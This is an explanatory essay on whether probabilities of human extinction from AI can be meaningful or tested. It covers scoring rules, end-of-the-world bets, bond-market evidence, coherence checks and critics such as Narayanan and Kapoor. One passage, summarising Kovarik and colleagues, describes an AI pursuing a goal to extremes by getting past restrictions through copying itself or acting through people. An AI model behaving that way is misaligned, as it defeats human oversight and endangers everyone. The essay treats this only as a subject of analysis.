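# Probabilities of human extinction that can never be scored: what they mean and how they can be tested

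## Why an extinction forecast cannot be scored in the usual way

An extinction probability is a person's estimate of the chance that humanity dies out, usually from a particular cause and sometimes by a particular date. Researchers have estimated this chance for pandemics, nuclear war and, most often in recent years, artificial intelligence, where it is informally called p(doom). *Not Even Wrong*, a sceptical essay from the Cosmos Institute, traces the name to an inside joke of the late 2000s among "rationalists", a loose online community interested in reasoning under uncertainty. The essay's figures run from 0% (the investor Marc Andreessen) to at least 95% (the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky), and it gives a mean of about 14% from surveys of AI researchers. However, people often mean different events by "doom".

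In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a post warning that AI could kill everyone. The post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on keeping AI systems in line with human intentions, publicly agreed and put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade" (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). Axios called such warnings "impossible to validate or appraise".

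Hubinger's number is more definite than most because it comes with an event and a deadline, but neither outcome would show it to be wrong. If people are still here in 2036, that is the result a forecaster who said "a bit over 10%" thought more likely. If everyone dies in 2033, something Hubinger gave a real chance has happened, and nobody is left to compare the forecast with anyone else's.

No single outcome can refute a probability strictly between 0 and 1. A dry day, for example, does not refute a 30% chance of rain. Weather forecasters can still be scored because they issue thousands of forecasts and soon learn the outcome of each one. For extinction forecasts, outcomes can be missing in several ways, which cause different problems for scoring.

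### How scoring works when it works

A *credence* is a person's degree of belief in a claim, from 0 to 1. *Resolution* is the point at which a forecasting question is settled. *Calibration* is how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 20% of the events they give a 20% chance will happen. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) measured the calibration of 202 users of Metaculus, a public website where people earn points for accurate forecasts. On questions with a scheduled answer, such as which party would control the US Senate after an election, events these users gave a 25% chance happened 23.2% of the time.

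Calibration can only be measured over many settled questions, so a single forecast can't show whether a forecaster is calibrated. Calibration is also too weak a test by itself. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the example of a forecast for Seattle's maximum temperature on 4 July that repeats the historical record of temperatures for that date. Such a forecast is calibrated by construction, but it adds no information to that record.

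Forecasting tournaments therefore grade each forecast with a scoring rule, a formula that takes the stated probability and the outcome and returns a number. Write *r* for the reported probability and *x* for the outcome, with *x* = 1 if the event happens and *x* = 0 if it does not. The two standard rules, which go back to Brier in 1950 and Good in 1952, are:

Brier score = (*r* − *x*)², lower being better

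Log score = ln *r* if the event happens, ln(1 − *r*) if it does not, higher being better

Both are *proper scoring rules*: a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting her true credence. The proof for the Brier score is short. If her credence is *p*, her expected score from reporting *r* is

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The last term does not depend on her report, and the squared term is zero only when *r* = *p*. The expected log score is *p* ln *r* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *r*). Its slope, *p*/*r* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *r*), is positive when *r* is below *p* and negative when *r* is above *p*, so the expected score is again highest when she reports the probability she believes.

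Someone who believes an event has a 20% chance of happening expects a Brier score of 0.16 from saying 20%, 0.20 from saying 0% and 0.25 from saying 50%. Lower scores are better, so forecasters expect to do best by reporting what they believe, though the margins are small.

Reporting an honest probability gives the best expected score only because both outcomes count. If the event doesn't happen, a forecaster who said 10% gets a Brier score of 0.01, one who said 1% gets 0.0001, and one who said 0% gets a perfect 0. The lower forecast always scores better in that case, whatever anyone had reason to believe. Forecasters normally have a reason not to go too low, because if the event does happen, a forecast of 0% gets the maximum Brier penalty of 1 and an infinitely bad log score. An extinction forecast carries no such risk, because nobody would be left to score it if extinction happened.

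### How the answer goes missing

The most obvious problem is that no one would survive to record that extinction had happened. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) reviews ways to pay people for honest answers that nobody can check. It puts this case in a separate class, in which the truth will be revealed but its revelation makes the reward meaningless. Lehmann's example is a pandemic that causes a major catastrophe, after which experts would have little interest in being paid.

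A deadline beyond the forecaster's life is a different problem. Metaculus has carried the question *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* since November 2017, and by October 2025 about 1,800 people had answered it, with a combined forecast of 1%. It should resolve on 2 January 2100, when a forecaster who was 20 at the opening will be about 102. If the answer is no, later generations can score the forecasts. But most of the forecasters cannot expect to collect a reward under either outcome, so every forecast has the same expected payoff, and they have no reason to lie or to think hard. The same problem affects long-range questions about events short of extinction. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) uses the number of people whom pandemics will kill in the next century as its example of something "unresolvable during our lifetimes".

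Many p(doom) figures have no deadline. The claim that "AI will eventually wipe us out" can never be shown false, because a believer can answer "not yet" for as long as humanity survives. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a single extinction probability can be informative when its time horizon, assumptions, evidence and endpoint are clear, and that without them two people may seem to disagree when they are describing different circumstances. Adding a deadline makes it possible for the forecast to be wrong, but if extinction happened, nobody would be left to score it.

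Finally, the question may be counterfactual. Policymakers want to know how much safer a measure would make the world, so they need to compare the risk with the measure to the risk without it, but only one of the two cases will ever happen. Karger and colleagues give the example of how a US decision to double its funding for the World Health Organization would affect the chance of a pandemic that kills more than a million people. Even with perfect records, nobody could observe how many people would have died if Congress had decided otherwise. A question about how far a pause in AI development would cut the risk of extinction has this problem in addition to the others.

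### Rare checking and selective checking

It would be natural to put the whole difficulty down to how seldom anyone can check. That is the wrong diagnosis. Suppose the organisers of a tournament settle only a few of their questions, chosen by lottery, and pay out on those alone. If each question has a fixed chance *q* of being among them, the expected Brier score becomes

*q* × [(*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)]

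and the best report is still *r* = *p*. Multiplying everything by the same constant moves nothing. Lehmann gives the example of asking researchers whether ten published studies would replicate. The answers can all be honest so long as there is some chance that at least one replication goes ahead.

Checking forecasts only rarely weakens the incentive to work on them. Suppose the prize is $1,000 minus $1,000 times the Brier score, and the organisers check one question in a thousand. A report that is ten percentage points off costs its author one cent in expectation. Few people would spend an afternoon reading to save one cent, but the organisers can fix this by offering a bigger prize.

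No prize fixes a rule under which payment depends on the outcome. Let the score count with weight *w₁* if the event happens and *w₀* if it does not. Minimising the expected Brier score now gives

best report = *w₁p* / [*w₁p* + *w₀*(1 − *p*)]

The best report equals the belief, *p*, only when the weights are equal or the forecaster is already certain. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gives the general result that, under any proper scoring rule, the optimal forecast is proportional to the weight times the true belief.

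Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 20% chance of extinction and can collect payment only if humanity survives. If humanity survives, she loses *r*² for having reported *r*. If it doesn't, she loses nothing she will notice. Her expected loss is 0.8*r*², which is smallest at *r* = 0. The log score gives the same answer, because ln(1 − *r*) is highest at *r* = 0. Forecasters who believe 1% or 90% should also report 0, so their reports don't reveal which of these probabilities they believe. In a sense, 0 correctly answers a different question, which is how likely it is that humanity has died out given that people are around to pay the forecaster.

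Forecasters also have an incentive to understate the probability of a catastrophe that falls short of extinction, though the incentive is weaker. If there were a 10% chance that the organisers would survive the catastrophe and be able and willing to pay, a forecaster who believed it had a 20% chance of happening would do best by reporting about 2.4%.

Lehmann gives a more everyday example, in which a manager asks an adviser for the probability that the firm will go bankrupt next quarter. The firm will pay her at the end of that quarter. If it goes bankrupt, she gets nothing, whatever she said. If it survives, she looks most accurate if she put the risk at zero. So she says zero, "regardless of the true risk". The firm can avoid this problem by giving the fee to a bank, with instructions to pay her according to her accuracy even if the firm no longer exists. This would not work for human extinction,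 because no one would be left to carry out the instructions.

The mathematics concerns what a score can enforce and does not show that any forecaster is lying. Hubinger was not playing for points, and many people answer honestly because they care about the answer. Still, some forecasters have noticed the loophole. A commenter on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a Metaculus user who recommends the lowest possible probability on the extinction question, since it would earn the most points if humanity survives and after extinction "no one will be interested in the outcome". The user called this half a joke. The commenter suspected, without data, that other forecasters took it seriously, and advised readers not to defer blindly to Metaculus on such questions. The site's 1% cannot show whether the commenter is right, because a crowd that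 sincerely thinks extinction very unlikely would produce much the same figure as a crowd protecting its points.

Hoga and Lehmann offer better evidence that incentives of this general kind shift forecasts. They studied questions that can settle early in only one direction, such as whether a president will dissolve parliament before the end of a term. A "yes" could be scored next week, but a "no" has to wait for the deadline. Forecasters who prefer to get points sooner therefore give more weight to "yes", and by the formula above their best report is higher than their actual belief. If they value early points 1.5 times as much as later ones, and any "yes" would come early, they should report about 27% when they believe 20%. In the Metaculus data, events of this kind to which forecasters gave 25% happened only 17.1% of the time, compared with the 23.2% for scheduled events. The gap persisted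 when Hoga and Lehmann balanced the two sets of questions by topic and compared each forecaster's own results across the two sets.

People might also overrate the chance that something dramatic happens, which would produce a similar gap. But Hoga and Lehmann report further support for the impatience explanation from 197 questions that can settle early only as a "no", where impatience should push forecasts the other way. If Metaculus points, which mostly carry no money, can distort forecasts about parliaments, they may also distort forecasts about extinction.

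Formal scoring biases extinction forecasts downward, but public reputation can bias them upward, because audiences tend to look back at forecasts only after a disaster. Lerch and colleagues simulated this by comparing a forecaster who made the best possible prediction each time with one who deliberately added a large constant to that prediction. Over all 10,000 cases, the first had a mean squared error of 0.67 and the second 6.96. When they counted only the most extreme 5% of outcomes, the second did better, with an error of 1.61 against 2.12. In the formula this is the case where *w₀* is zero, and the best report is always 1, a certain calamity. An AI accident that killed thousands would probably greatly improve the reputation of everyone with a high p(doom), whether or not their reasoning had been any good. So any formal score may push a person with a public number towards zero, while the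 attention that follows smaller disasters may push them towards alarm, and neither pressure has much to do with the actual risk.

There are four main responses to this problem. The first is that the number is meaningful without a score because it expresses a real degree of belief, which people use when deciding what to do. The second is that the evidence does not justify any single number. Cosmos Institute takes roughly this view, using the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where one can calculate the odds, and uncertainty, where one cannot. The third, used by Karger and colleagues, is to keep the number but replace the missing outcome with other people's forecasts. They pay skilled forecasters to predict what a separate skilled group will say. The fourth is to forecast events that people will live to see, such as early warning signs of a catastrophe, or what happens if a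 government or a company takes a particular step.

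## The case that the number is meaningful without a score

Defenders of extinction probabilities start from the view that a credence, like a preference, is a fact about a person, and that it guides what she does whether or not anyone ever scores it.

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, worked out this view in his 1926 essay *Truth and Probability*. Ramsey doubted that people could measure a belief by how strongly they feel it, since they often feel almost nothing about the things they are surest of, so he looked at what they do. In one of his examples, a traveller at a crossroads thinks he knows the right road but sees someone across the fields whom he could ask. How far he will go out of his way depends on how much trouble the wrong road would cause and on how sure he is. If the wrong road would add an hour to his journey, and he would go up to six minutes out of his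 way to ask, he is giving himself about a 10% chance of being wrong. An observer can infer this from his choice even if he never learns where the other road led.

### Prices for tickets nobody can cash

Bruno de Finetti, an Italian statistician, reached a similar view independently a few years later. On this view, a person's credence in an event is the price at which she would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. Ramsey and de Finetti both saw that her prices for different tickets have to be consistent with each other, because otherwise someone can trade with her in a way that guarantees she loses money.

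Suppose a woman gives a 5% chance to AI wiping out humanity by 2100, but only a 3% chance to humanity dying out by 2100 from any cause. A bookmaker sells her a ticket for 5 cents that pays $1 if the first event happens, and buys a ticket from her for 3 cents that pays $1 if the second happens. She is now down 2 cents. If AI kills everyone, the dollar she wins cancels the dollar she owes. If something else kills everyone, she owes a dollar and wins nothing. If humanity survives, neither ticket pays. She loses at least 2 cents whatever happens. Nobody can guarantee a loss like this for a person whose credences are *coherent*, meaning that they obey the rules of probability.

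The betting argument fails for extinction if it is taken literally, as an argument about cash. Nobody could collect on a ticket that pays out if humanity goes extinct, so anyone who buys one loses the money in every case where money is still useful. The only price that avoids a sure loss is zero. Zero is also the probability that a scoring rule rewards forecasters for reporting when they can collect only if humanity survives.

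This problem affects Ramsey's own version less, because he considered money bets a rough instrument and based his full theory on preferences between whole ways the world might go. Someone can prefer a slightly poorer world with a 1% risk of extinction to a richer one with a 2% risk without needing a payout. But her choice also depends on how bad she thinks extinction would be. Ramsey devised a way to separate belief from value by comparing many gambles, but few people who state a p(doom) have faced nearly that many choices about extinction.

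### Accuracy that nobody measures

In *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (1998), the philosopher James Joyce based his argument on accuracy instead of betting. He started from the idea that a credence should be close to the truth, meaning as near as possible to 1 if the claim is true and to 0 if it is false. One way to measure the distance is to square the difference between the credence and that 1 or 0, as the Brier score does.

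The woman with the mismatched tickets does badly by this measure too. Compare her credences, 5% for extinction by AI and 3% for extinction by any cause, with a rival pair of 4% and 4%. These are the total squared errors in each possible outcome:

| Outcome by 2100 | 5% and 3% | 4% and 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives | 0.0034 | 0.0032 |
| AI kills everyone | 1.8434 | 1.8432 |
| Something else kills everyone | 0.9434 | 0.9232 |

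The second pair is closer to the truth in every row, so she can know that her credences are needlessly inaccurate without knowing anything about the future. Joyce proved that, given certain assumptions about how to measure distance from the truth, every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that is closer to the truth in every case. Later work showed that coherent sets have no such alternative on the Brier measure. Richard Pettigrew, in *Accuracy and the Laws of Credence* (2016), used the same approach to defend other rules, including one for how credences should change with new evidence.

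A forecast of extinction can be close to the truth or far from it even if nobody survives to measure the difference. Likewise, a guess at how many people were alive on some day in 10,000 BC can be close or far off, although nobody will ever count them. A forecaster who cares about accuracy rather than payment also has no incentive to say zero, because she counts the outcome in which she is dead along with the others.

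However, the accuracy argument gives nobody a way to find out whether 1% or 20% is closer to the truth. It also requires that there be a truth for a credence to be close to. "Humans will be extinct by 2100" is either true or false, but philosophers disagree about whether there is any fact about what would have happened under a policy that nobody adopted. The argument is therefore weaker for estimates of how much a pause in AI development would reduce the risk.

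### What the number does in a decision

People usually want an extinction probability because they have to decide something. Suppose a safety measure costs 1 unit and removes a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that would cost *L* units. If the probability of the catastrophe is *p*, the measure lowers it by *p*/10, so the expected benefit is *pL*/10. The measure is worth its cost when

*pL*/10 > 1, or *p* > 10/*L*

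If *L* is 1,000, the threshold is 1%, and the decision depends only on whether a person's estimate is above or below it. Someone who puts the risk at 2% should buy the measure, and so should someone who puts it at 90%, so their disagreement about p(doom) makes no difference to this decision. Someone at 0.5% should refuse, although her estimate is much closer to 2% than 2% is to 90%.

The threshold depends on the stakes and the price of the measure. If *L* is only 100, the threshold rises to 10%, so someone who puts the probability at 2% would no longer buy the measure, though someone at 90% still would. If *L* is 10,000, someone at 1% should pay up to 10 units and someone at 90% up to 900. They would agree on a cheap measure, such as a reporting rule for AI companies, but might well disagree on an expensive one, such as stopping development for a decade.

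More generally, a measure that costs *c* and removes a fraction *f* of the risk is worth taking when *p* is above *c*/(*fL*). The fraction can matter more than the probability. Someone who puts the risk at 10% but thinks a law would remove only a thousandth of it expects a benefit of 0.0001*L*. Someone who puts the risk at 1% but thinks the same law would remove a fifth of it expects 0.002*L*, twenty times as much, and so has more reason to support the law.

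Defenders of the numbers add that people who decline to state one still have to decide. As in Ramsey's crossroads example, a government that accepts these values for the stakes and the effect, with *L* at 1,000, but still turns the measure down is acting as if the risk were below 1%. However, the formula is useful only for a middle range of stakes. If extinction is infinitely bad, any measure that reduces the risk at all is justified, whether the probability is 1% or 90%.

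### Betting on the end of the world

If choices reveal credences, a bet on extinction should reveal one too, provided the person betting on extinction can be paid. The economist Bryan Caplan (2017) solved this problem by paying the pessimist first. He gave Eliezer Yudkowsky $100 in January 2017, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. The bet's terms treat the world as not having ended if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth". Yudkowsky has the use of the $100 in the meantime, and Caplan gets his money back with a profit if he is right.

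It is tempting to read this as Yudkowsky giving extinction by 2030 at least an even chance. He receives 100 and expects to repay 200 × (1 − *p*), and these are equal when *p* is 50%. But $100 in 2017 is worth more than $100 in 2030, because its owner can invest it for 13 years. If the real return, meaning the return after inflation, is *r*, the break-even point is where

100 × (1 + *r*)¹³ = 200 × (1 − *p*)

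At a 5% real return, $100 grows to about $189, and the break-even probability is only about 6%. At 5.5% the money doubles, and someone who thought extinction was impossible could take Yudkowsky's side without expecting to lose. Caplan called the bet "primarily a bet that annualized real interest rates stay below 5.5%". In the comments under Caplan's post, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan, apart from the publicity.

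Other commenters pointed out that Yudkowsky might not pay. If Caplan thought there was a 5% chance of that, then at a 5% return the bet was worth making only if he put the probability of extinction below about 0.8%. Yudkowsky also wrote that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance". He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, while Caplan kept winning, and he had hoped, at least half jokingly, that Caplan's luck would help the world survive.

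A shorter bet reveals more about what the bettor believes. In 2026 Greg Colbourn, who is very worried about AI, took $250 from Caplan and agreed to pay him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to the same date. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) noted that he would now double his money in less than four years. The table gives the break-even probability for each bet, assuming the second lasts three and a half years.

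| Real return per year | 2017 bet | 2026 bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 5% | 6% | 41% |
| 5.5% | 0% | 40% |

So unless Colbourn wanted the publicity or badly needed $250, the bet suggests that he puts the chance of extinction before 2030 at 40% or more. That fits his views in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, which describes a similar bet for €10,000 that runs to the end of 2027. He expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) within five years and puts the chance of doom at about 90% if it arrives. His opponent put the annual risk of extinction at about one in ten million and wanted the winnings for animal charities. This bet shows that the two are on opposite sides of the break-even point but not how far apart they are, since the opponent would have had the same reason to accept if he had put the risk at 1%.

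Caplan argues that people who expect doom should be borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years, and says he has never met one who claimed to be doing so. This is a fair challenge to anyone who puts the chance of doom at 95%, but it is much weaker against lower estimates. If someone who gives doom by 2030 a 40% chance borrowed heavily, she would expect a 60% chance of being alive then and deep in debt. She may also care more about preventing the catastrophe than about enjoying her last years. Or she may act as if it can still be prevented, because otherwise nothing she does will matter.

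### What investors seem to believe

A bet between two people is small and shows only what they think. The market for government bonds is enormous, and some economists have argued that it already contains a bet of this kind. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, start from the reasons people save. If they expect AI to make them very rich in twenty years, they have less reason to save now. If they expect AI to kill them, they have less reason still. Either way borrowers have to offer more to attract savings, so real interest rates rise. The formula, which comes from Ramsey's later work in economics, is

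*r* = *ρ* + *g*/*σ*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is impatience, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and *σ* measures how readily people move spending from one year to another. With *ρ* at 1% and *σ* at 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real rate of 2%, and growth of 30% a year gives 31%. Extinction risk raises *ρ* because a chance of dying before next year discourages saving, just as impatience does. In an earlier forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that 30- to 50-year real rates were low and concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or investors were badly underrating it.

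The evidence is better for growth than for extinction. Using forecasts for up to 89 countries, Chow and colleagues found that real interest rates rise by about half a percentage point on average when expected growth rises by one point. Expected growth explains only a small part of the movement in rates, however. On mortality, they rely mainly on studies of individuals. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. Studies of people who carry the gene for Huntington's disease found that those who learned of it early were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that such effects on individuals need not raise interest rates across an economy.

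Even if the theory is right, interest rates can reveal only very large fears of extinction. Suppose every investor put the chance of extinction over the next decade at 10%, which is roughly Hubinger's figure. A bond that pays $100 in ten years would be worth a tenth less to them, so its yield would have to be about one percentage point higher. If they all put the chance at 1%, the yield would rise by about a tenth of a point, and if they all put it at 90%, by about 26 points. Yields often move by a point for ordinary reasons. Low real rates are therefore good evidence that investors as a group don't think extinction within ten years is nearly certain, but they don't show whether investors put the chance at 10% or 1%.

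A rise in interest rates would also not show whether investors expected high growth or extinction, since both push rates up. Many definitions of "doom" include catastrophes that people survive, and fear of these can lower rates by making savers want safe bonds. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" covers different things, which makes its effect on rates less clear. And an investor who thinks the market underrates the risk of extinction has little reason to correct it. She could bet on falling bond prices, but she would profit only if other investors came to share her view before extinction happened.

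Real rates have since risen. In a March interview, Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin put the US 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within historical norms. He thought this ruled out only the extreme case, in which investors confidently expect something like 30% growth soon. Robertson's *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (2026) reported a rate of around 3% by August. Kotok's *The Scott Bessent Trade* (2026) reported about 2.95% on 24 September, the month of Coxon's warning.

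The analysts whom Robertson interviewed attributed the rise to government deficits, economic growth and heavy borrowing by technology companies, which had issued almost $220 billion of bonds so far in 2026, against $108 billion in all of 2025. None of them mentioned extinction. They may be wrong about how much each cause contributed. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames deficits, because a fall in AI shares in early November left long-term yields almost unchanged. MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026) reported that yields had tumbled during October's fall in AI shares, then climbed again on fears that the Federal Reserve would raise rates. With so many plausible causes, nobody can infer a p(doom) from the level of rates.

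A more careful approach is to look at how yields change when news about AI arrives. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) studied 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell after the releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average for some bonds, and stayed down for about six weeks. They should have risen if investors were becoming more confident of either utopia or doom. The fall was concentrated in the 17 releases after which Metaculus users expected AGI sooner. An earlier version of the study also found that yields fell, a result that *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) calls a puzzle.

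In the simplest economic model, falls of this size mean that the average release cut expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or cut the annual probability of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. It would be odd if faster progress in AI had made investors think extinction was less likely, and a test by Andrews and Farboodi shows that this cannot be the whole explanation. Extinction would make ordinary bonds and inflation-linked bonds equally worthless. If only the chance of extinction had changed, the ratio between their prices would have stayed the same, but for long-dated bonds it changed.

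Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, also question whether the fall means that investors expect less growth. One explanation Andrews and Farboodi consider is that AI progress makes government bonds safer by improving the government's finances. Another is that the gains go to wealthy people who save much of their income. Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously, but that the data they have are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Bond prices therefore offer little help in deciding whether 1% or 10% is the better number.

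### What coherence can catch

Molly Hickman, a product manager at Metaculus, made a more everyday case for the numbers in 2024. She was replying to the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had argued that such probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy. Hickman argued that people make claims about the future anyway, in words that others understand differently. When the intelligence analyst Richards Heuer asked 23 NATO officers to put percentages on phrases such as "probably", their answers varied widely. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves used the word "negligible", which might mean 2% to one reader and one in a million to another.

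Hickman also argues that a numerical probability can be useful even for an event without close precedents. In the weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, her example, news articles variously suggested that Russia would not attack, that it probably would not, and that an attack was a "distinct possibility". Over the same period, the Metaculus forecast rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is a good argument for putting numbers on events with few precedents, but it is weaker for extinction, because readers could check the Ukraine forecast within three months.

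In another of her examples, one person puts extinction from AI at one in a million and another at 10%. Then a cyberattack that uses AI shuts down the US power grid for a day. The first person had given such an attack a 1% chance, and now raises their estimate of extinction to one in a thousand. The second had given it an 80% chance, and raises theirs only to 10.2%. Because they gave numbers, the two can see a difference in how they view the world that they could have missed if both had called extinction "unlikely".

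The first person's numbers are incoherent, though. Her credence today should equal the average of the credences she would hold after learning whether the attack happened, weighted by the chance of each. A 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand contributes one in 100,000 to that average, which is already ten times her starting figure. (Hickman calls the move tenfold, and a tenfold rise, to one in 100,000, would have been coherent.) The second person's numbers are coherent if he would have dropped to about 9.2% without an attack. Anyone can find such a mistake with arithmetic, without waiting to see whether humanity survives.

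The same kind of check applies to any set of extinction forecasts. A narrower event cannot be likelier than a wider one that includes it. The median answers in a survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts appear to break this rule. It also means that extinction by 2050 cannot be likelier than extinction by 2100. Someone who puts the chance of AGI arriving at 50%, and the chance of extinction if it does at 90%, must put the overall chance of extinction at 45% or higher.

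But a person can pass every such check with almost any number. Someone who puts extinction at 1% and survival at 99% is coherent, and so is someone who puts them at 90% and 10%. The two can also update on new evidence by the same rules and still be far apart. If they see a warning sign that is twice as likely when extinction is coming as when it isn't, the first person should move to about 2% and the second to about 95%. To get from 1% to 90%, the first person would need evidence that is nearly 900 times as likely when extinction is coming as when it isn't.

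## The case that no single number is warranted

If the rules of coherence allow both 1% and 90%, anyone who picks one of them needs a further reason, and critics doubt that anyone has one. Some people who give numbers share some of this doubt. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told the BBC that a p(doom) of 10% was "not unreasonable" but that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes both remarks and wonders what a sensible estimate would look like.

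Hubinger's figure met the same complaint. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, points out that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and that no field has a record of predicting one, yet most people who see "10%" beside Hubinger's job title will take it for an expert estimate. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that the figure sounds scientific but has no data behind it. (Shendruk's article also restates Hubinger's "within the next decade" as "by 2030", which is a much earlier deadline.)

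### Past cases, theory and judgement

Narayanan and Kapoor had made a much fuller version of this argument in 2024, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They object to governments using extinction forecasts, though they don't mind them as an academic exercise and accept that people can give probabilities to one-off events. They think p(doom) calls for evidence, just as an announced 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years would. A forecaster can try to convince a sceptic with past cases, a theory or her own judgement, but they argue that all three fail for AI extinction.

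Car insurers estimate risk by taking a *reference class*, a set of similar past cases such as drivers in the same city, and counting how many had accidents. Their estimate might vary by 20% depending on which past data they use, which is good enough for insurance. Political events are harder to estimate this way, but Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, has argued that even a Greek exit from the euro had precedents of a sort, such as failed negotiations and withdrawals from international agreements. For human extinction caused by AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps with the main unknowns, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

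More data would not necessarily solve this. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal discusses a study of over 13,000 terrorist attacks across 50 years, which found that the chance of an attack falls regularly as the death toll rises. Extending that trend to the whole human race gives a three-in-a-billion chance that terrorists will cause extinction in the next 50 years. But the trend holds over about three orders of magnitude in death toll, and the extension adds seven more. If the trend bent down very slightly, the probability could be 1,000 times lower. AI has caused far fewer deaths than terrorism, so there is less data to extrapolate from, and those deaths involve today's systems, not the future ones that people fear.

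A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases, as it does with asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, so they can work out how often much larger ones should happen. Data from nuclear weapons tests and some physics then show how large an impact would have to be to fill the sky with dust and ruin agriculture worldwide. This works because the system is purely physical. With AI, the unknowns are technological progress and how people govern it. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions behind these estimates far shakier than those used for asteroids. The estimates also don't address whether people would stay in control.

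A reader's comment under the essay adds that astronomers can calculate the risk from asteroids if nobody does anything, and then how much a deflection programme would reduce it. AI risk has no such baseline, because without human activity there is no AI, and companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making them useful. If a forecaster gives only a p(doom), we therefore can't tell how much safety work they have already assumed.

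In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) asked what a proper theory would need. They examined the hypothesis that almost any goal would lead to human extinction if an AI pursued it to the extreme, without taking a position on whether this is true. A model that could test the usual argument for the hypothesis cannot use "humans" or "harm" as basic terms, because part of the argument is that people can't define such things precisely. The model must also let the AI dismantle almost anything around it and get past restrictions, for example by copying itself or acting through other people. And experts must be able to solve the model, or they can't prove anything with it. Each requirement makes the model more complicated, so meeting them all may be extremely hard. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that the dynamics behind extinction might be "invisible to current scientific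 methods" whether or not the risk is real. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that there is no adequate theory, but it gives no reason to think the risk is low.

The remaining basis for a number is judgement. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, experts and *superforecasters*, who are generalists with top records in past forecasting tournaments, spent months trying to persuade each other. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction from AI by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, and the superforecasters' median was 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the forecasters' written reasons and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer. They don't think a good track record helps either, partly because only an impossibly long one would reveal a habit of overestimating very rare events.

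### Who has to justify what

Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion is partly political. They argue that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that restricts the open release of AI models, for example, has to explain why to the people and companies who benefit from them, and a forecaster's estimate of 10% does not provide that explanation.

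However, as another reader commented, uncertainty weakens the arguments on both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably *increase* the risk of extinction, and it is hard to see how they could know that if nobody can estimate the risk. In reply to the worry that forecasts might be too low, they say that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom. But a company that builds a dangerous system also imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it, and they too can ask for a justification. So the argument shows that an unexplained estimate of 10% is a poor basis for a ban, but not that a government may act as if the risk were zero.

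In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, which they call "normal" even though they were transformative. In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that they expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. They think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast society is transformed. They favour many kinds of defence and want the most neglected, society's resilience, to become central. They sum up their worldview in four theses, none of which is an estimate of extinction risk. Their emphasis on resilience fits the 2024 advice to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

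### The reference class problem

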